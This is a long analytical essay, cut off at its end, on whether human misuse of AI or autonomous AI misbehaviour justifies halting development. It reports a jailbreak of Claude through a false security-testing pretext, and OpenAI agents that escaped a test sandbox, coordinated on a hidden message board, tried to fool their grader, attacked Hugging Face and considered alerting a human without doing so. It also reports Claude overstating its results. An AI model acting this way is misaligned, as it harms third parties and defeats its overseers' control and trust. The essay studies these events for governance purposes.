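# Human Misuse and Autonomous AI Misbehavior as Grounds for Halting AI Development

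## Two kinds of AI incident, and what can be halted

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and increasingly run them as agents, which are programs that take a task, break it into steps, and then write code, operate other software and search the internet for hours or days with little supervision. An agent can also do harm unsupervised, either because a person uses it to attack a victim or because it does damage that none of its operators asked for while working on a task they regard as harmless.

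People who agree that human misuse of AI and autonomous AI misbehavior are both bad disagree about how to respond. Some would respond to criminal use of a model by restricting who can use it, and would consider halting AI development only when the model itself misbehaved. Others give serious harm the same weight whether a person or a model initiated it, and still others think that neither kind of incident counts against the technology. Two incidents, ten months apart, illustrate the disagreement.

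### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that someone was using its Claude models to break into other organizations' computer systems. Anthropic described the operation that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labeled GTG-1002.

The group chose about 30 targets among large technology companies, banks and other financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, and government agencies in several countries. It used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer, and wrote software around it that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and assigned them to many copies of Claude at once. Most of the tools those copies used were ordinary, publicly available security-testing programs.

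Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators lied, telling it that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was taking part in a defensive test. It helped that each small job looked innocent by itself. This was a jailbreak, meaning any way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

After that, the model did most of the work. In one sequence that Anthropic reconstructed, Claude spent one to four hours mapping a target's network, finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and, later, exploring the system from inside. Midway through, a person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. Claude then gathered login credentials, tested what each one gave access to, and moved on to other machines. In a database theft, it spent two to six hours copying records and sorting them by intelligence value, while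 a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. It inferred this split from the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, faster than anyone types. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so the estimate may omit planning the group did elsewhere, which is one reason to doubt how autonomous the campaign was. Even if the estimate is accurate, it measures labor rather than decision-making. People decided when to go from surveying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper, and which data to take and keep.

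Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, few compared with the number of targets. Claude often overstated its findings. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went. People had directed the work much more closely in an earlier set of intrusions, which the company had found in June 2025, and Anthropic was most struck by how quickly this had changed.

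### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face's production systems while OpenAI was testing the agents.

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own agents. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what three outside researchers found in six days on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They were not paid, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they sifted it with copies of GPT-5.6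 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They list this as a limitation. Their counts of agents and messages come largely from searches of the message record and are more reliable than their tallies of what individual agents were trying to do, which they had no time to check in detail.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. An agent receives a target program and has to break into it through one specified flaw, then prove success by retrieving a secret string of characters. The instructions limited the agent to that flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the test in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching outside systems. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal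 store that many agents shared, and they used this store to get out of the sandbox.

Outside investigators estimated that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and collaborate with other agents. OpenAI used this model only internally and never planned to release it. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with more safeguards.

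The trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when an agent in training could not reach a file it needed and left a note in the shared store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and began adding their own. On June 26 agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the store. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to the test, noticed that agents were using the store as an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI then found the intrusion, took the compromised system down and closed the flaw it knew about. It let the cyber tests resume on July 7.

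It launched tens of thousands of agents. At about 23:00 UTC on July 8 one of them, stuck on a task it had come to treat as impossible, started a new message board by writing a request for help into the name of a folder in the store. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13 roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, gave each other assignments, and agreed on words for claiming a shared resource or vetoing a plan. They spent much of this effort looking for a way to fool the program that would grade their tests.

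On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on them. Hundreds of agents left their tasks to join the attack. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during this stretch took part, and about 700 did over the whole period. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and expanded their access from a single server to administrator-level control of several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

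The attack petered out after about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including those coordinating it, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some external process killed them, though they found no record of what it was. On July 13 Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

No person ordered any of this. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a study by two Georgetown University researchers who apply criminology to the incidents of that summer, draw the line with some care: the attack had no human director, but people had made the test environment, given the agents their access and assigned the work that led up to it. The orders that did circulate came from other agents. Nor did the agents mistake the attack for part of the test. In the written reasoning that the models produce as they work, the outside investigators found agent after agent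 noting that Hugging Face lay outside the task. One that went ahead anyway gave its grounds as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent declined to take part at all. A few considered alerting a human, and none did. (Words like "considered" and "declined" need some caution with machines. Lemieux and Abouzeid use such verbs only to report what a reasoning trace contains, and make no claim about a mind behind it.)

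The public learned of this in stages. On July 16 Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity inside the company, and on July 20 they connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI said publicly on July 21 that its models were responsible. The message board became public on August 5, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two long reports followed three weeks later.

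Hugging Face's first announcement of the attack, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), shows how it looked to a victim with no inside knowledge. The disclosure described an autonomous agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions, and offered two guesses about the underlying model. The model might be a commercial one that someone had jailbroken, or one with open weights, meaning that its developer has published its parameters, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. Both guesses suggest that an outsider had got hold of a model. In fact, the models were in their own developer's test environment, and the developer had turned down their safeguards.

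### Who chose the goal, who chose the means, who could have stopped it

The two incidents have a lot in common from the victim's side. In both, software did nearly all the hands-on work, faster than any human team could, and both Anthropic and OpenAI described their models' actions as "autonomous". The share of the work that a model does is therefore a poor way to tell the two kinds of incident apart, and asking about choice and control works better.

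In the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the harmful goal. They wanted intelligence, picked the organizations to steal it from, and then used Claude to do it. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff gave the agents a goal that involved attacking software, but the software was a practice target in a closed exercise. The agents chose to attack Hugging Face because they expected to find something there that would help them pass. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) initially described the break-in as a search for the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were looking for information about the grading program. On either account, no person or agent set out to hurt Hugging Face, but the agents used seriously harmful means to reach a trivial goal.

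That puts more weight on who chose the means. In the GTG-1002 case, Claude selected the weaknesses to exploit and wrote the code, but people had designed the framework it worked in and a person approved each escalation. The OpenAI agents chose for themselves at every step, including setting up a channel through which to cooperate. They also went against their task description, which named the one flaw they could use, so they were not just misinterpreting an open-ended order.

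GTG-1002's operators could have stopped their attack at any of the points where Claude waited for approval, and Anthropic did stop it once it knew. OpenAI owned the machines, the models and the test, and could have ended the test run at any hour. The company as a whole did not understand what the run was doing, although some staff had seen the message board in May and others had seen it in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, by the company's own findings, it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood what the board was. Hugging Face eventually shut the attackers out, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover the connection.

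The agents had a procedure for blocking one another's actions, but it did not stop the break-in. When one agent got access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, it first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the email was never sent.

The two categories follow from these answers. Human-directed misuse is a person deliberately using a model to cause harm. Autonomous misbehavior is a model taking harmful or unauthorized actions that nobody running it intended. A model's developer is the company that trained it. Its operator is whoever is running it on a given task, which may be a customer, an outside testing institute or the developer itself. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic was the developer and the hacking group was the operator. In the July tests, OpenAI was both the developer and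 the operator.

In September 2025, Claude broke its developer's rules while doing what its operators wanted, whereas the OpenAI agents broke the rules of everyone concerned. Lemieux and Abouzeid make such comparisons systematic by defining every departure in relation to an audience whose rule the agent broke: the user who set the task, the developer, a third party whose systems the agent touched, or a safety constraint. Their scheme helps clarify the word "misaligned", which people in the field use for a model whose behavior departs from what its developer and its operators intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) applied the word to the July agents. It fits Claude's conduct in the espionage campaign less well. Anthropic certainly did not intend its model to spy for anyone, and a critic could fairly call a model defective if a cover story can talk it into espionage.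 But the harm happened because an operator wanted it, and the definitions used here depend on that.

A real incident can also involve both kinds at once. When Claude gave the GTG-1002 operators credentials that did not work, it did something neither Anthropic nor the operators had asked for. The harm in that case fell on the spies and is of little concern, but a person could direct a model to attack one network and the model could then damage another on its own. Investigators would need to determine who intended each harmful act, because a single label for the incident would hide the differences.

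Identifying who or what carried out an attack, which investigators call actor attribution, is also different from explaining why it happened. OpenAI had identified the actor in the Hugging Face break-in within a day or so of its July 19 alert. Explaining what led the agents to behave as they did has taken much longer, and researchers can still reasonably dispute how much was due to the models and how much to a test that contained unsolvable tasks.

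### What a halt would reach

In its report on the campaign, Anthropic asked why it should continue to develop and release models if people can misuse them for cyberattacks on this scale. It answered that the abilities that helped the attackers also help defenders, and that its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyze the campaign. The question covers both development and release, but a company can stop them separately, and they expose different people to risk. People who call to "halt AI" often don't specify which one they mean.

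"Halt" can refer to at least three measures. A deployment suspension withdraws a finished model from some or all of its users. A training pause stops the training or internal testing of models, whether or not they are on sale. An industry-wide halt stops frontier training at all the leading developers, by agreement or by law. All three differ from access controls, which limit who may use a model and for what, but leave it running. Examples include identity checks, account bans, filters and restricted versions. Anthropic turned to access controls after GTG-1002.

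| Measure | Finished model in customers' hands | Model in training or internal testing | Other developers' models | Open weights that people have already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment suspension | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training pause | No | Yes | No | No |
| Industry-wide halt | Only if its terms also cover sales | Yes for training; testing depends on its terms | Yes, for the models they have yet to train | No |

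Suspending deployment would have cut GTG-1002 off from Claude, but unless Anthropic had been able to single out the right accounts, it would also have cut off every programmer who used Claude Code for ordinary work. It would have done nothing about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI stated in a July 28 update that the research model had never been intended for public release, so there was no deployment to suspend. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but the copies that joined the attack were running inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards, and withdrawing the product from customers would not have affected them. Suspension also works only if the developer holds the only copy of the model. Hugging Face analyzed the attack on its own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that its developer could not have switched off.

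A training pause would have had the opposite effect. The espionage group would still have had Claude Code, since Claude was already a finished product. The pause would have stopped the July attack if it had covered tests as well as training, because the break-in happened during an evaluation. When OpenAI halted work on the research model on July 25, it stopped both training and inference (running a trained model), and it did the same for the models derived from it.

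Pausing training addresses the stage at which the behavior may have formed. Much of agent training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and a reward for success makes the behavior that earned it more likely. Shortcuts that score well are rewarded too. OpenAI found that one agent, which had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original, gained access to the original, copied it and collected the reward. A company that suspects its training is teaching such habits has a reason to stop training, regardless of who its customers are. For the GTG-1002 campaign, the equivalent reason would have to be that training had made Claude too easy to fool or too good at hacking, and both concern what the next model should be like more than any emergency in the current one.

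A pause on internal testing makes little sense unless the company also delays releasing the untested models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how dangerous its models were before deciding what safeguards they needed. A company that stopped such tests after an accident but kept releasing models would know less about how dangerous those models were.

The main argument for an industry-wide halt over a pause at one company is that it covers the other developers. If OpenAI stops and its competitors do not, any risk in the general method of training persistent agents continues elsewhere. But a halt to training only prevents new models, and does not by itself stop anyone from misusing a finished one. If the whole industry had stopped training in September 2025, an espionage group with access to Claude would still have had that model and would have lost only the stronger successor. Whether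 preventing the successor justifies a halt depends on how much more harm it would enable, and a single incident gives limited evidence for that forecast.

Suspending a product works against people who misuse it but is close to useless against a model that misbehaves in its developer's own laboratory, and a training pause has roughly the opposite strengths. This helps determine which measure fits an incident, but not whether the incident is a good enough reason to use it. GTG-1002 was a deliberate attack on about 30 organizations by a group that meant to harm them. The Hugging Face break-in hit one main victim and a few outside accounts, and it came out of an exercise in which nobody meant any harm. Someone judging by damage and intent may find the espionage worse, while someone who asks whether the developer can still control what it is building will worry more about the break-in. Which kind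 of incident justifies which kind of halt depends on which of these is the right test.

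## The view that only a model acting against its operators should halt development

People who hold this view judge an incident by whether the developer still controls the model it is building. They would respond to the GTG-1002 campaign by tightening access, and would halt development only for cases like the Hugging Face break-in.

### The gatekeeping argument

Proponents argue that misuse needs a person, who has to reach the model, usually through an account the developer can watch, and then ask it for something. The developer can intervene at each of those points by checking who the customer is, training the model to refuse, filtering the output or closing the account. Police and courts can sometimes deal with the person afterwards, and the prospect of arrest deters some people, though probably not a state-sponsored group working from its own country. Anthropic banned the GTG-1002 accounts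 without cutting off its other customers.

Shutting down a misbehaving agent achieves much less. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of two models, and all copies of a model have the same parameters, so another copy in the same situation is liable to do the same thing. To remove the tendency, the developer has to change the model or the way it trains models. People who hold this view therefore connect autonomous misbehavior with a training pause.

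Claude broke into systems for people who had told it they were security testers, so it was doing roughly what its operator wanted, and Anthropic had failed to keep a bad operator out. In July 2026 there was no bad operator, because OpenAI's own staff were running the agents, and the agents still left their task. If a developer can't keep a model on task under those conditions, screening customers more carefully won't help, and the next model trained the same way may well have the same problem. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) similarly separates unintended behavior from deliberate attacks and makes the choice of remedy depend on the difference.

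A developer trains and tests a model before it has any customers. An identity check at the point of sale would have done nothing in July, because there were no buyers yet.

This last step needs a qualification, because "access control" in computer security also covers limits on what a program can reach. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to try to train a model that doesn't pursue bad goals. In case that fails, the second is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting which systems it can reach and monitoring what it does. Such restrictions can stop a model from misbehaving in the laboratory, which rules about who may use it can't do. OpenAI's sandbox was a restriction of this kind, but it had gaps.

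OpenAI has since concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, it could have avoided the incident without halting development by running its internal tests under those safeguards. The best reply for supporters of a halt is that containment gets harder as models improve. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser during an expert-led assessment and combined them to escape the browser's sandbox. This was not misbehavior, because the assessment was meant to find out whether Astra could do it. But a developer that relies on containment has to keep strengthening it as models get better at finding flaws.

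### OpenAI's two pathways

OpenAI published *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, shortly before it began releasing the model. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on what safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

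OpenAI wrote that for models like this, it has to cover two pathways to severe cyber harm. Malicious people could use the model, or the model could take unauthorized, misaligned actions, which could cause harm "even in the absence of a malicious user". OpenAI noted that the second pathway applies to internal development as well as external deployment.

That is very close to the timing step of the gatekeeping argument, and the company's remedies differ as one would expect from the argument. Against malicious users, OpenAI described trained refusals, filters, stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky, and a limited release of Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a small group of testers. Against unauthorized actions, it described alignment training, isolation of its training systems, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop it mid-task. OpenAI also paused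 some of its training because of the Hugging Face incident.

The document gives much less support to the claim that *only* unauthorized behavior should hold up development. OpenAI wrote that it needs to address both misuse and unauthorized actions during development as well as before deployment. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it worked on protections against both. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI imposed stricter safeguards on it because of its capabilities, whether a criminal directed it or it acted on its own. A delay of some weeks to improve filters is far from a halt, but the company that suffered the most serious autonomous incident so far treated both risks as reasons to slow down.

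### What Amodei rests his call on

Eleven days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to make models more capable at a slower rate. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), which he feared could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face break-in.

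The essay's opening list of AI's risks includes misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, but misuse is not one of the two things that convinced Amodei that everyone should slow down. His own company, Anthropic, had exposed the GTG-1002 campaign ten months earlier, and it responded with bans and better detection while continuing development. An accident at a competitor did help convince him, though by his account it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

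Amodei explained why by separating how capable the agents were from how misaligned they were. In his view, the July agents were badly misaligned but not capable enough to do great damage. A swarm with the same misalignment and greater capability could be catastrophic. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. His argument relies heavily on this forecast about capability, and misuse incidents also provide evidence about capability. He also saw the break-in as more than one company's blunder. Similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if this one had happened to it.

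He asked for less than a halt, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, described as including offices, access badges and company laptops. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes a later passage in which he wanted permanent evaluators to prevent and document "internal alignment incidents". So his proposals, like his reasons, were aimed mostly at what happens inside laboratories.

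*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors and efforts to make the plan "more than just talk". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026).

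None of these endorsements amounts to the view that only autonomous misbehavior should stop development. Altman wrote in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, "When we talk about ‘pacing’, we do not mean ‘stopping’". Musk had backed a six-month pause in 2023, long before either kind of incident. Hassabis had written in July about cyber, biological and nuclear risks alongside self-improving systems, so his concerns covered both harms that people direct and harms that they don't.

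Amodei himself came closest to the gatekeeping argument that November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model, he continued, depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He mentioned holding a model back only in connection with loss of control. But he still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, though he promised to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how Amodei would know when that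 had happened. The complaint is reasonable, because anyone who says that misbehavior justifies a halt needs to say how much. Amodei evidently thinks that the July break-in did not justify one.

### How much one incident should change a belief

Invented numbers can illustrate the claim that a break-in a model chooses to commit is better evidence than one it commits on a spy's orders. Only the changes in the numbers matter.

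Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.3 chance that current alignment methods fail, meaning that they don't reliably make models do what developers intend. If the methods fail, the chance of a serious autonomous incident in a given year is 0.8. If they hold, it is 0.2, because accidents happen anyway. Now picture 100 possible worlds. The methods fail in 30 of them, and 24 of those have an incident. They hold in the other 70, and 14 of those have one. So 38 worlds have an incident, and the methods fail in 24 of the 38. After seeing an autonomous incident, this person should put the chance of failure at

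0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

For misuse, suppose that criminals and spies have a 0.5 chance of succeeding in using a model whether the alignment methods fail or hold. Then a misuse incident occurs in 15 of the 30 worlds where the methods fail and 35 of the 70 where they hold. After an incident, the probability that the methods fail is 15 out of 50, or 0.3, the same as before.

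The result depends mainly on the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2. Someone who thinks that a test with impossible tasks and reduced safeguards would make even well-aligned agents misbehave might replace the 0.2 with 0.6, which raises the belief only to about 0.36. So the July incident is strong evidence only if it would have been unlikely at a developer whose methods worked.

Both kinds of incident are also evidence that models are capable of serious harm, since a model that breaks into a company has shown that it can, whether the idea was its own or a person's. Suppose the belief that models have this capability starts at 0.5, independent of the belief about alignment, and that an incident of either kind is three times as likely if they have it as if they don't.

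| Belief (all figures invented) | Before any incident | After a misuse incident | After an autonomous incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods fail | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Models are capable of serious harm | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both are true | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The bottom row shows the combination that Amodei fears. A misuse incident raises that risk by half, even though it reveals nothing about alignment, so misuse does bear on whether to halt. Someone who would stop training once the combined risk passed 0.2 should stop after either kind of incident.

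But someone with a limit of 0.35 should stop only after the autonomous case, however many more cases of misuse occurred. Each would push the capability belief closer to 1, but the alignment belief would stay at 0.3, so the combined figure could never exceed 0.3.

The view is most defensible if there is a limit to how much misuse can count toward a halt. Misuse can then move people closer to supporting one, but those whose threshold is above that limit would support a halt only if a model misbehaved.

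### Cockpit doors and grounded aircraft

Aviation regulators seem to follow the same rule, grounding an aircraft model when it works against its pilots but not when people misuse it. After hijackers seized four airliners on September 11, 2001, US regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors, and the aircraft types involved stayed in service. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Its flight-control software had pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor while the pilots struggled to pull it up.

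The 737 MAX grounding is an imperfect comparison. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not ground the plane but told pilots how to counter the fault. The eventual grounding lasted twenty months in the United States, while Boeing developed and flight-tested a fix. It was therefore a deployment suspension, which would have done nothing about the July break-in. It also had a clear end because engineers could find and rewrite the faulty software, whereas nobody can yet identify which of a model's parameters make it break out of a test.

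On the morning of September 11, the FAA responded to the hijackings by ordering every civilian aircraft over the United States to land, and commercial flights did not resume until September 13. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft, but passenger screening had just failed four times, and the authorities didn't know how many more hijackers were on board other flights. When the authorities can't tell whom to keep out, stopping everyone for a while makes sense, even though the harm is entirely human. For AI, this supports suspending a product while its developer works out which accounts belong to attackers. It supports a training pause much less, since the FAA's order stopped people from flying aircraft but did not stop anyone from designing them.

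A locked cockpit door protects the controls only if the person behind it is trustworthy. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing 150 people. Google DeepMind would treat a powerful model as an untrusted insider for the same reason.

### When obeying is the failure

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse the kind of work the GTG-1002 operators requested, so when Claude obeyed them, it failed to do what its developer intended. That is an alignment failure too, although under the gatekeeping argument Claude's obedience is a sign that it was working. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra also depend partly on the model itself, which the company trains to refuse harmful requests and respect safety restrictions.

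The two problems may also share a mechanism. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, AI researcher Richard Ngo said that getting one AI to lead another into doing something bad is in some sense the same technical problem as jailbreaking, except that jailbreaks usually come from humans. Some of the July agents joined the attack after reading messages from others already attacking. A model that is easily led may be vulnerable to both spies and other agents.

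If this is right, misuse is more likely when alignment methods fail than when they hold. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, again invented numbers, a misuse incident raises the estimated probability of failure from 0.3 to about 0.39, a real increase but much smaller than the rise to 0.63. The size of the increase depends on how convincing the deception was. The GTG-1002 operators used a cover story that might have fooled a human contractor. Helping someone who had openly announced a plan to rob a bank would be much stronger evidence that a model was badly trained.

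Ending a halt once models reliably obey their operators would solve the problem that caused it but could make misuse worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines how alignment techniques can increase the risk of misuse, depending on who has access to them, because a person who can use them can adapt a model's goals to their own. A model that reliably follows its operator is safer with an honest operator but more dangerous with a malicious one.

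### When the gate can't hold

The other objection is that safeguards are part of the technology. If no developer knows how to build a model that determined people can't jailbreak, then vulnerability to misuse is as much a property of current models as a tendency to break out of test environments. Blaming a developer for weak safeguards makes sense only if someone could have built better ones.

Supporters of the view can answer that a developer with weak safeguards should keep its model off the market, or sell a restricted version, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking abilities. Neither step requires anyone to stop training. This answer fails once the weights have been published or stolen, or if the model is so capable that a single customer who gets past the safeguards could cause a catastrophe. A developer that expects either situation has a reason not to train the model, even if the model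 would follow every instruction from the developer's staff.

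## The view that harm counts the same whoever directed it

A developer that decides not to train a model because criminals would get hold of it is halting over misuse alone. Some people think this is as good a reason to halt as a model misbehaving on its own. They judge an incident by how much harm the model did, or how much a stronger one could do, and they don't discount the harm because a person asked for it.

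The simplest argument for this view is that the victim suffers the same harm either way. A company whose private records have been copied has to shut the intruder out, replace its passwords and work out what it lost, whether the intruder was a spy or a stray AI agent. Hugging Face at first guessed wrong about who had attacked it, and the mistake made no difference to the damage.

Some writers take the same approach to much larger harms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists failure to control powerful AI alongside misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in as sources of catastrophe. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* groups together models that "inflict, or are used to inflict, large-scale harm".

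This argument works well for compensation. But a halt can't undo damage, so past incidents matter to it mainly as a guide to future ones, and two equally damaging incidents can imply different futures. The damage may also differ. The GTG-1002 group had a use for the data it stole and sorted it by intelligence value, while the July agents were looking for a hint about a test. Most victims would probably rather lose their files to the agents. To count both kinds of incident equally toward a halt, one has to argue that they lead to similar future harm.

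### After the first instruction

Richard Ngo comes close to that argument in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk from October 2024 that drew on his research at OpenAI. He proposed that people who work on AI risk stop distinguishing between misuse and misalignment. He said AI systems were still tools at the time, but as they became agents, people would misuse them by telling them to do something autonomously. The systems would then behave much like misaligned agents, "except for the very first bit".

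Ngo thought that researchers who tried hard to prevent misuse would end up doing much of the work needed to prevent misalignment. Monitoring what models do takes much of the same infrastructure as monitoring what users ask for. A deceptively aligned model, which behaves well until its situation changes, poses a similar problem to a model in which someone has planted a hidden trigger, or backdoor. In both cases, researchers look for rare inputs that radically change the model's behavior.

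Ngo also thought that policy should depend more on which actors are involved than on whether a human or an AI is in charge. He pointed out that state militaries have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, though people usually discuss them as something terrorists might build with a freely available model. States will have AI whether or not models are open, so someone worried about states might favor more open models, which help defenders. Similarly, a misaligned model on a lone server is a different problem from one that serves a million people or runs throughout a major military. He therefore proposed a single category, the "misaligned coalition", for any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, and said that it is usually unnecessary to know who is in charge of the group.

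The espionage campaign only partly fits his description, because GTG-1002's operators returned after the first instruction, for a few minutes at a time, to approve each escalation. But they intervened much less than the people behind the intrusions Anthropic had found three months earlier. If that trend continues, a misused agent and a misaligned one will become harder to tell apart by watching them work.

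Whether a person gave the first instruction still matters more for deciding on a halt than for monitoring. Cutting off that person can end a misuse campaign, but in July there was nobody to cut off. Ngo's talk was about how to organize research and policy, and did not discuss which incidents should stop development. His argument supports building common defenses against both problems, which is compatible with halting for only one of them.

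### Between accident and misuse

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), AI researcher David Krueger criticized a similar distinction because he thought it misdescribed how a catastrophe would come about. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparable.) He wrote that "accident" suggests nobody could have predicted the catastrophe, which excuses developers who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests someone intended it, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expected the cause to fall between the two, because most people are somewhat selfish and some will accept a risk to everyone else in exchange for a large personal gain. For that reason, he expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulators stopped them.

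Many of the replies defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, and later clarified that he mainly objected to using the two words as a dichotomy. Seb Farquhar took Krueger to mean that negligent but unintended harms might make up most of the risk, and placed such harms between the two categories.

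Other commenters thought the distinction was worth keeping under better names. Rob Bensinger wanted to ask only whether developers intended the bad outcome. If someone tried to become a dictator using an AI and lost control of it, Bensinger would count that as an accident, because a person's goals no longer matter once they are completely unable to achieve them. A commenter called zeshen argued that the categories help people choose a response, as they do with guns. Better safety protocols can prevent an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, legislation and security can reduce school shootings, and better international relations can reduce the use of guns in war. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns and that the distinction might be useful in "some very limited contexts".

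Krueger's description fits the July break-in fairly well. Nobody at OpenAI intended it, but the company had resumed its cyber tests despite earlier warning signs. Classifying an incident as autonomous misbehavior means only that the people running the model didn't intend the harm, and they may still have been careless.

### The slope and the avalanche

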